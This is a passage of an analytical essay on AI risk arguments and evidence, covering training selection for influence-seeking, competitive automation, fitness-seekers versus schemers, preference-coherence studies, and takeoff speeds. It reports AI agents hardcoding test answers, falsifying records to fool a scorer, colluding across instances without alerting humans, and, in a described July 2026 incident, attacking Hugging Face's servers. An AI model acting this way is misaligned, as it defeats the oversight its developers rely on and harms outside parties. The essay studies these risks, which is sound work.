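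Christiano doubted that this early start would be enough. If a sophisticated system still has an imperfect idea of the goal, making it a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as making that idea a little more accurate. He said he didn't know how often training would find influence-seekers. He thought it very plausible that they would turn up by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would do so almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid them.

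Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the starting ratio depends a good deal on where a system's abilities come from. Language models first learn to predict human text, which directly gives them human-like behaviour. Nice behaviour in human writing usually isn't part of a plot, so a model that imitates it probably isn't plotting either. Byrnes illustrates the role of imitation with made-up figures for a difficult proof. An untrained model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of producing the proof, a model trained on text 0.1 per cent, and a fully trained model 30 per cent. On these figures, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement, and later training accounts for the rest.

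Training on human approval then removes incoherent and bad-tempered behaviour, but leaves the ratio of sincere to strategic niceness unchanged, as in the 1,000-policy example. Byrnes expects the ratio to worsen when developers train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, because this rewards success by any means the checker misses. He bases this partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that such models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. He also expects that a future kind of AI will learn entirely from rewards, without imitating people, and so will have no sincere niceness to begin with. If he is wrong about that, his case is considerably weaker, though he thinks language models would also get more dangerous as trial and error made up more of their training.

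A related argument concerns fitness-seeking, or aiming at whatever gets a system selected, such as reward or a high evaluation score. In the limit of very strong training, the systems with the highest reward would be those that explicitly pursue it, and better training methods should approach that limit. Byrnes thinks this is a real danger when the reward depends only on outward behaviour and results, because such a reward cannot distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things". He hopes that a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking could distinguish them, as he believes the human brain's rewards do for compassion, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

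Influence-seekers would also be hard to remove. If an overseer gives more influence to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to get influence. Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system. They work only while the overseers understand more than the systems they oversee. Once AI systems can outthink people, oversight has to be automated too, and the automated overseers could themselves seek influence. The systems don't need to share an ultimate goal for this to happen. One could want influence to protect a number in a database, and another to write poems.

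### Competition and the production web

Christiano's selection argument applies to an economy as well as to a training run, since firms also keep whatever works. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, develops this idea. In his main story, technology firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it move faster and negotiate better deals, so their competitors have to use it too. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, robots and software replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

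Each company now behaves roughly as if it wanted to maximise production in its sector. People get plentiful cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

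Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks automating themselves instead of falling out of use, and it ends the same way each time. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it makes little difference who leads. Competitive pressure similarly keeps automation going regardless of which companies are involved, because it replaces slow producers with fast ones. Making one company's AI safe might therefore achieve little if the pressure remains.

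Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave an evolutionary version of the argument in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems that companies copy, modify and replace would meet these conditions, so he expects selfish and power-seeking traits to spread among them even if no developer wants this. But selection can also favour docility, as it has in cattle, which farmers have bred for thousands of years. Hendrycks's argument is much stronger if AI systems, or firms that people no longer understand, do the selecting.

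In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano asked why any company in the story would want to maximise production if its AI served its shareholders. He agreed that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal, as it does people today, but argued that it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. A firm run for its shareholders can automate everything, join the production web, produce as efficiently as its rivals and still pay out the profits. If the shareholders get nothing, Christiano thought the likely explanation was that somebody had delegated to a system that valued production for its own sake, which is an ordinary alignment failure.

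Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The calculation is relevant if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the system to stop asking, despite the system's warnings about the consequences. Every board wishes the others would stop giving up oversight in this way, but they cannot agree on a deal. Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment. He said an aligned system would explain the situation to its board and look for a way out.

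Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much efficiency AI systems would lose by keeping human values. Christiano thought the loss was very small even over cosmological time, while Critch thought that ignoring human values could give a real advantage early on. They seem to have had different kinds of loss in mind. Suppose one economy reinvests everything and grows by 30 per cent a year, while another diverts 1 per cent of its investment to human welfare and grows by 29.7 per cent. After fifty years, the second economy is still 89 per cent as large as the first. But if the second economy also waits for human boards to approve its deals, and this cuts its growth to 15 per cent, it is less than a third as large after only ten years. In this example, consulting people slows growth far more than looking after them does, so much depends on whether AI systems will keep serving people who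 have stopped checking on them.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, thought governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China produced well over a third of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that the competition was going to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. A handful of governments could then slow it down, and could bear large losses to do so. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single system would take over the world.

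Shulman's and Christiano's replies are convincing if each AI system serves its own users well, as both assume. If the systems don't, competition makes things worse by encouraging people to deploy systems they would otherwise have kept back. Competition also gives buyers a reason to want long-range planners, as Kosoy argues on economic grounds, which lends some support to convergence of form. But it also creates pressure in the other direction, because an agent known to pursue its goals by any means will have trouble finding partners, and a reliable dislike of cheating can be very valuable in a trading economy.

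Byrnes answers the competition argument differently. He expects one superintelligence to get far enough ahead to stop any rival from appearing, and it would need to be only consequentialist enough to do that. John von Neumann cared about many things besides long-term outcomes, and Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of him could still prevent rivals from arising. So competition influences AI goals most when progress is slow or spread out enough for many systems to compete over many rounds.

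### Reflection and successors

Competition might also occur between preferences within a single mind. People care about how they act as well as what happens afterwards, so someone may refuse to lie even when a lie would have better results. Byrnes uses "consequentialist" for preferences about the state of the world after an action, especially long after it, and "pure consequentialist" for a system that has only such preferences. According to the reflection argument, a system with both kinds of preferences will gradually discard the non-consequentialist ones if it thinks hard enough about them.

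The classic reason to expect convergence is the money pump argument. Suppose a man prefers pears to apples, plums to pears and apples to plums, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader can keep offering him swaps until he runs out of pennies. In a 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that agents who can't attach consistent weights to the possible paths into the future will lose resources they could have used. A capable system that notices these losses has a reason to become more consistent.

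Byrnes objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. The man in the example is making a mistake only if he cares solely about which fruit he ends up with. If he enjoys bartering, spending a few pence on it may be reasonable. Requiring an agent to be consistent doesn't determine what its preferences are about, so it doesn't establish that they must be about the distant future.

Byrnes thinks the claim that consequentialist preferences will displace an AI's other preferences is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he is a bit uncertain. He argues that a superintelligence will optimise only what it wants to optimise, whereas some people who make the claim treat optimisation as a force acting on the AI from outside. Others, he says, imagine non-consequentialist preferences as rules that the AI follows grudgingly while looking for loopholes, but a person who sincerely wants to be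 a good friend may put all his intelligence into being one. Byrnes originally named Yudkowsky as someone who expects pure consequentialism by default, then added a caveat after a commenter said he had misread Yudkowsky.

The same commenter offered a version of the argument that Byrnes found harder to dismiss. An AI that prefers not to commit murder itself won't necessarily build a successor that shares this preference, but an AI that wants more people to be alive will, because a successor indifferent to human life would get in the way of that goal. Preferences about one's own conduct need some additional mechanism to carry over to a successor. For example, someone who sincerely hates picking up insects may be happy to hire another person to do it, and has no reason to want that person to hate it too.

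Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI has a 90% chance of passing such a rule on to the next. The rule would then have about a one in eight chance of surviving twenty generations. A laboratory whose systems designed a successor every two weeks would get through twenty generations in just over nine months, so a fast takeoff could leave plenty of time for the rule to be lost. This calculation assumes that nobody checks for the rule and restores it.

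Byrnes replied that some preferences survive the handover to an AI's successors even though they aren't about the distant future. An AI that wants a person to have power eventually might lock him up somewhere safe, take over the world and hand it to him later. An AI that wants him to keep power continuously can't do this, and would want its successors to keep him in power too. Byrnes suggested that a sense of responsibility might also protect rules about one's own conduct, since someone who builds a robot to murder his friend has still been a bad friend.

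The commenter answered that a preference for keeping somebody in power is still consequentialist, because it concerns what happens in the world. This is right under the broad definition given at the beginning. But it means that AI systems could all converge on consequentialist goals and still behave very differently. One might take over, while another might let people correct it. The successor argument gives some reason to expect preferences about the world to outlast rules about an AI's own conduct, but much less reason to expect those preferences to disregard what happens to people along the way.

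Instrumental convergence also somewhat weakens the reflection argument. Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals, and Gallow found a bias towards preserving desires. A system that cares about honesty and wants it to keep mattering has a reason to protect that preference from its own later reasoning. So reflection might preserve whatever mixture of values training produced. That would protect a good mixture, but it would also make a bad one hard to correct.

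Reflection also doesn't give systems the same goals. Getting smarter corrects false beliefs, because a system with bad astronomy makes bad predictions and can discover its errors. A system that values paperclips gets no similar correction. It can understand human morality perfectly well, predict what people will approve of, and still value paperclips. Different systems might come to share some values because they learned from the same human texts. Experiments could test this, but the shared values would then come from the training data rather than from intelligence itself.

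### How much does the abstraction predict?

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo accepted that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but doubted that one could infer much from this abstract point about the years before such a system exists. He compared it to Yudkowsky's earlier emphasis on AI that repeatedly improves itself. Researchers then obtained powerful abilities another way, by training large neural networks on many chips. Ngo argued that someone told in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have become less confident in the importance of self-improvement, even without knowing what the revolution would be. In the same way, the argument from consequentialism to extinction needs the extra premise that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant.

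Yudkowsky replied that his claims about self-improvement had not turned out false. They were about how a system could go far beyond a high level of ability, he said, and deep learning was a way to reach that level. He also thought that calling the real world messy tells people very little unless they can say in which direction the mess pushes. Ngo answered that it pushes away from what the abstraction alone would suggest. Yudkowsky allowed that another surprise was possible, but thought expecting one particular helpful surprise was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball had come up right.

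Yudkowsky's positive evidence is the Apollo programme, in which brains that evolved for life on the savannah got people to the Moon. He thinks this worked because the pattern behind goal-directed thought is simple, and simple patterns carry over to very different circumstances. Apollo is good evidence that planning ability can generalise a long way, but weaker evidence about motives. The people who planned the Moon landings also had families, professional pride and objections to killing, and most of them kept these while doing the work. Yudkowsky treats such scruples as cases where people don't notice that their own thinking is consequentialist. But if we can redescribe any scruple as a way of steering towards some outcome, knowing that a system is consequentialist does little to help us predict what it will do.

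Even if Ngo's objection is right, sufficiently capable systems may still become dangerous planners eventually. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks the systems before that point matter most. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that people don't have to build AI with long-term consequentialist motivations that would stay safe under extreme optimisation. They could use systems of intermediate ability, whose motives need only be good enough for the work they do, to help make later systems safe. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, identified a similar crux in the conversation with Ngo when he asked whether people would have a fairly long period to study AI before it becomes dangerous, and whether what they learn would still hold for the dangerous systems that come afterwards.

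## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

Researchers can now test parts of both accounts on existing AI systems. If the Get What You Measure account is right, systems under pressure to score well should do so in ways their developers did not want, especially on work that is hard to check. This prediction has held up well. The convergence thesis implies that more capable systems should plan more consistently and give power more weight in their choices, whichever company trained them. The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it comes from models that were already old by late 2026.

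### Cheating to score well

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes several forms of it as routine: models write the expected test answers into a program instead of making the program work, train on questions they will later be tested on, and downplay problems when reporting on their work.

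According to a summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. At that rate, a model that passes 50 out of 100 such tasks has cheated on at least 8 of them, and its honest success rate is at most 42 per cent. METR also analysed 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour and found deception in about 25 of them. In five, the deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. One agent, for example, widened a confidence interval so that a cheated solution would look plausible to a human reviewer. The 16 per cent figure applies only to very long tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often models cheat in everyday use.

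A model may cheat out of habit, because writing in the expected answers was often rewarded in training. Or it may be fitness-seeking, meaning that it looks for anything that raises its score, in which case it will also find tricks it never practised. New kinds of cheating are therefore better evidence of fitness-seeking than kinds the model practised in training. Redwood Research considers the misbehaviour of current models still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking. The essay also mentions that much of the misalignment Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 probably arose because he was giving them very difficult, large tasks. That fits the overoptimisation experiments, where problems begin once the easy gains have run out.

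### Why training might favour fitness-seeking over scheming

A schemer is a system that performs well in training only because this serves some long-term goal of its own, like the influence-seekers in the second part of Christiano's post. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), another Redwood Research essay, argues that training may favour fitness-seekers, which just want to score well, over schemers. Both can earn the highest possible score, and both have a single goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer must also reason that it should score well only while this helps with its long-term goal. That condition never comes into play during training, so it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

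This argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that the extra reasoning puts a model at any disadvantage. A system that plans well in general might be able to work out, whenever it needed to, that a high score helps with its long-term goal. Redwood Research also mentions a third possibility, a patchwork of narrower drives that together happen to produce high scores, and thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

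Much also depends on what exactly the system wants. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1. A system might aim for a high total reward over the whole episode, or only for a high return on its current action. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and the two systems behave identically in training. But the first could be much more dangerous, because an episode that lasts for months might give it enough time to take over the world, whereas a single action hardly would.

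A third system might have the goal of being selected and deployed by developers, even if that means getting less reward. Such a system is much harder to detect. Suppose a company offers a model full control over its own reward inside a sealed-off computer, and truthfully tells it that this is a test. If a system whose goal is reward believes the offer, it will probably set its reward to the maximum and reveal its goal, while a system whose goal is to stay in use will behave well.

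Testing could therefore make the remaining problem harder to see. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 seek reward, 30 are sincere and 10 seek to stay in use. If the test exposes 54 of the reward-seekers and the company discards them, 46 models are left. The share seeking to stay in use rises from 10 to about 22 per cent, but the sincere share also rises, from 30 to 65 per cent. So discarding the models that fail clearly helps in this example. Retraining them until they pass is riskier, because they may learn to distrust the test. Redwood Research expects competition to push companies towards retraining, since the alternatives are to deploy a visibly misaligned model or to fall behind.

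### From high scores to disempowerment

A Redwood Research essay describes four ways in which AI systems that seek only a high score could lead to disempowerment, even though their owners can simply give them one. Redwood Research considers such systems safer than schemers in several respects. Their aims are modest, they tend to misbehave openly at first, and each instance (a separately running copy of a model) seeks only a high score for itself, so it would readily report another instance for a reward.

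The first does not require any system to act with hostility. Fitness-seekers do good work only where somebody might check it, and safety research is very hard to check. A company that relies on them could end up with a lot of impressive safety research that is wrong in ways nobody notices, while its capabilities research goes well because experiments give quicker feedback. This is the gap Christiano describes between what is easy and hard to measure, occurring within a single laboratory.

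Fitness-seeking may also fail to last. If one instance takes on an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps because somebody gave it an ambitious task, it has a reason to pass the goal on through shared files and memory. Instances that want only an immediate high score have little reason to protect that motive. Redwood Research mentions the chatbot Grok, which for a time called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X, as a case of an odd trait spreading between instances. That trait was conspicuous and did not last, so the example shows that traits can spread between instances, but not that a long-term goal would replace fitness-seeking.

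If an AI system needs few resources to be satisfied, others can bribe it easily. A rival company or another AI system could promise it a high score in return for help against its developers. A sufficiently capable system that started out pursuing a proxy might also come to seek power, because it concludes that the surest way to keep its score high is to remove the people who could lower it.

Redwood Research calls this analysis speculative and discusses possible remedies. Developers could reliably give such systems most of what they want as long as the systems appear to cooperate. Developers could also use inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that it may cheat, so that cheating doesn't teach it to defy its instructions. Redwood Research considers inoculation prompting promising but expects none of the remedies to be enough for systems far more capable than people.

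### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of language models are coherent enough to count as a set of values. They used 23 models and 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and made it answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

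They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better than y by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If it's better by 2, the figure is about 98 per cent. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the more consistent the preferences are.

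Larger models fitted the formula better. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles of the kind shown by the fruit preferences in the money pump argument. Three outcomes allow eight patterns of strict preference, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce cycles a quarter of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models value some things as a means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad ending with some probability. The larger the model, the more its ranking of the starting situations reflected where they were likely to lead, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the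 option with their highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

This is some support for convergence of form, since a planner needs fairly stable preferences about outcomes. But consistent preferences don't imply a drive to act on them, just as a film critic could rank 500 films consistently without trying to get any of them made. The method also measures only preferences about states of the world, so it can hardly detect a preference about the model's own conduct, such as an objection to lying. It would therefore give the same kind of result for a consequentialist and a strict rule-follower.

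The forced choice creates another difficulty. If a model always answers "A", whichever outcome is labelled "A", then asking in both orders gives an even split, and the analysis treats the model as indifferent. This is a reasonable way to cancel out a bias towards one position, but it doesn't distinguish a model that values the two outcomes equally from one whose answers don't depend on the outcomes. Nearly all the evidence also consists of stated preferences, which may not match how models act.

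The study's most direct test of power-seeking provides little support for the convergence thesis. Mazeika and colleagues scored the outcomes by how much power they would give an AI, then checked whether models preferred the ones that gave more. Models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, which neither rose nor fell with capability. More capable models were more averse to coercive power, with some exceptions. If capability alone led models to value power, both preferences should have risen with capability. However, a scheming model would presumably also claim to dislike coercion.

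One result matches Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems would protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and larger models ranked these futures lower, particularly when the reversal affected strong preferences. However, they point out that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Do models want the same things?

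The same study found that models' preferences grew more alike as the models became more capable, even across different companies. Politically, most models clustered towards the left. Some of the shared preferences were strange. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, although it might deny such preferences if asked directly.

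Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that this apparent convergence of ends comes from training data, because the models learned from largely the same text. Models trained on the same text can agree even where it is mistaken, so their agreement is no reason to expect the same ends from a capable model trained on different text.

Part of the increase might also come from less noise in the answers. Suppose two models have identical values, but half of the variation in each one's measured preferences is random. The correlation between their measured preferences will be only 0.5, compared with 0.9 if a tenth of the variation is random. Larger models answer more consistently, so they could look more alike even if the similarity of their underlying values didn't change with size.

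Separating these explanations would require training equally capable models on very different text and comparing their values. The convergence thesis, at least in its strongest form, predicts that the values would still grow closer. *Utility Engineering* includes no such experiment, but it reports that researchers retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and that the new preferences carried over to unfamiliar scenarios. This suggests that the values of present models depend on their training data. Shared training data could still be dangerous, because a bad value learned from it would appear in many companies' systems at once.

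### Consistent errors and random ones

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models actually fail this way. If the right answer to a question is A, a model that answers B every time has a consistent error, and a model that wavers between B, C and D has a largely random one. Statisticians call these bias and variance:

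error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if all of a model's mistakes are consistent and 1 if they are all random.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, programming problems that unit tests could check, and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. Because harder questions need longer reasoning, which might have explained the result, the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, though about as accurate.

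The effect of size was less uniform. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Separately, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

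From this, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure doesn't show that consistent errors are growing less dangerous relative to what the system can do, though, because it gives only their share of the total. These made-up figures show the problem:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
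|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Larger model | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 70% |

The larger model is more incoherent, but it makes only about a third as much random error as the smaller one, so it would be better at carrying out a long plan.

Averaging also reduces random errors. In an experiment with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging sixteen attempts by the larger model in the table would reduce its variance from 0.07 to about 0.004 and its error-incoherence from 70 to about 13 per cent. Hägele and colleagues point out that a system acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions. However, it can sometimes check a plan several times before acting, and several systems can check each other.

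The most important limit of *The Hot Mess of AI* is that its tasks had correct answers, and the researchers believed that the scoring matched what people wanted. They divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers meant. They worry that if the objective is badly chosen, the gap between it and what the developers meant would eventually account for most of the error, since more capable models reduce all the other errors. This is very close to the Get What You Measure account. The study is therefore evidence against systems that steadily pursue goals of their own, but it gives no reason to worry less about proxies, and its conclusion recommends more research on reward hacking. All the commercial models it tested date from the first half of 2025.

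### Does a capable system have to be single-minded?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader objection to the convergence thesis in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026). He thinks that people who expect AI to destroy humanity by seeking power have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says their argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complex. He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. But he accepts that power-seeking could become a real risk, and offers a more moderate version of the argument for it.

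One critic answered that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, seen in markets, biology and computer security, among other places, and doesn't depend on a particular model's psychology. The critic argued that today's models don't seek power because they aren't powerful enough yet, and that anyone who managed to build a strong system that didn't seek power would soon face a stronger one, built by somebody else, that did.

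A defender of Amodei replied that a system can recognise an incentive without acting on it. A programming agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software and still just write the code, because training has shaped it to do the sort of thing that produces good code. People are often like this too. Experts in established fields tend to see the right move from long practice, while novices try to calculate everything from its consequences. The defender admitted that the Moon landings, which Yudkowsky also cites, took more than habit.

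The critic's claim that models will seek power once they are strong enough is hard to test, because any model that doesn't seek power can be called too weak. The defender's claim is easier to test, because it predicts what a programming agent will think about when given a programming task. It would count against the claim if agents started planning to gain control of other people's computers during such tasks, and roughly that happened six months later.

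### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be done in the required way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day examination of the incident, carried out at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

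Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had found a general way to work out the answers to the test. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of everything they did and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

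Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
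| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of them and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

So most of these agents were pursuing a proxy that existed mainly in their own interpretation of a paper. Yet 66 of the 100 also aimed to gain access and infrastructure useful for many purposes, as convergence of means predicts for systems with almost any goal. Another company's servers can be useful even to an agent whose only goal is to pass a test. The incident is therefore fairly strong evidence that pursuing a proxy can lead to seeking power as a means, but much weaker evidence that these agents valued power for its own sake or had any plans for it beyond the test.

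It also counts against Amodei's defender, though not decisively. The agents went far beyond their task when the intended approach failed, and they generally knew it. Many noted that the attack was out of scope, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One argued that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. But one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. Another asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third vetoed it as social engineering. Training had given the agents some rules of conduct, which occasionally held, so they were not pure consequentialists.

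The agents' cooperation is harder to explain. According to Redwood Research, fitness-seekers should be selfish, which would make it fairly safe to use one to watch another. In July the agents shared discoveries freely, and some ran experiments to gain information for the others, though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Of the agents whose records the investigators had, only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

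Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer by improper means and believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. But at least one agent gave up a very large remaining budget because others persuaded it to. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, so they may have treated messages from unfamiliar agents as requests from collaborators. Whatever the reason, safety plans that rely on AI systems reporting each other look less secure than they did before July.

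Most of the deception was meant to fool the automated scorer, which was the only reason agents gave when they explained why they wanted to alter their records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records, about 7 per cent, contained entries that the agents had falsified, all of them apparently small tests. The AI analysts found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. A schemer would have cared most about hiding from people, so this fits fitness-seeking better. That is limited comfort, because a human investigator would read the same records.

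The agents were also messy, as *The Hot Mess of AI* would predict. They confidently built wrong theories about why their computers kept restarting. One agent proposed something risky, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another impersonated a colleague by accident. But they also debunked each other's bad predictions and repeated each other's experiments before relying on them. The group kept the same aim for days while individual agents blundered and ran out of time. Measuring the errors of one model at a time would miss this group behaviour.

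There are good reasons for caution about these findings. The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making a number of mistakes and suspected that it was too charitable to the agents. They had no access to the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they had marked it. One reader still objected that such restrictive terms made the investigation far less independent than an air-accident inquiry. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from the investigation whether training had produced fitness-seekers or whether an impossible task made ordinary agents act like them.

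Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives her personal reading of the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She thinks it is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with publicly known reward hacks from six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She expects that within another six months frontier agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. A commenter suggested a simpler interpretation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task and that communicating and hiding information happened to help.

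Both interpretations fit what the agents did, but they call for different precautions. If the commenter is right, solvable tasks and proper isolation would prevent most of this behaviour. The benchmark's many impossible tasks give that view some support. If Cotra is right, more capable agents will behave this way in other situations too, and the agents' willingness to work for a group they had just discovered is a reason to take her view seriously. The investigation did not cover how the same agents behave when they can succeed honestly, which one would need to know to decide between the two interpretations.

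## How fast is a takeoff likely to be?

The case for a fast takeoff rests mainly on a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The loop doesn't need new chips, because a better algorithm lets a laboratory's existing computers run more copies of a model or a more capable model, either of which adds to its research workforce. But easy discoveries run out, so the loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

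### A workforce that doubles itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress is slowing, even though the workforce keeps doubling.

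Suppose instead that the doublings take two papers, then three, then four and a half. They now last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Some limit would stop the growth before then, but the model could still describe much of the rise.

Eth and Davidson capture the difference in a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles each time the cumulative research effort doubles. An improvement counts as a doubling if it adds as much thinking as running twice as many copies would. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, there are also twice as many of them to do it, so each doubling takes

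2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is above 1 the doublings get shorter, and when it is below 1 they get longer.

In this illustrative example, the first doubling takes three months in every row:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in all | Twenty doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.933 | 1.6 months | 22 months | 34 months |
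| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.91 | 1.072 | 5.6 months | 42 months | 126 months |

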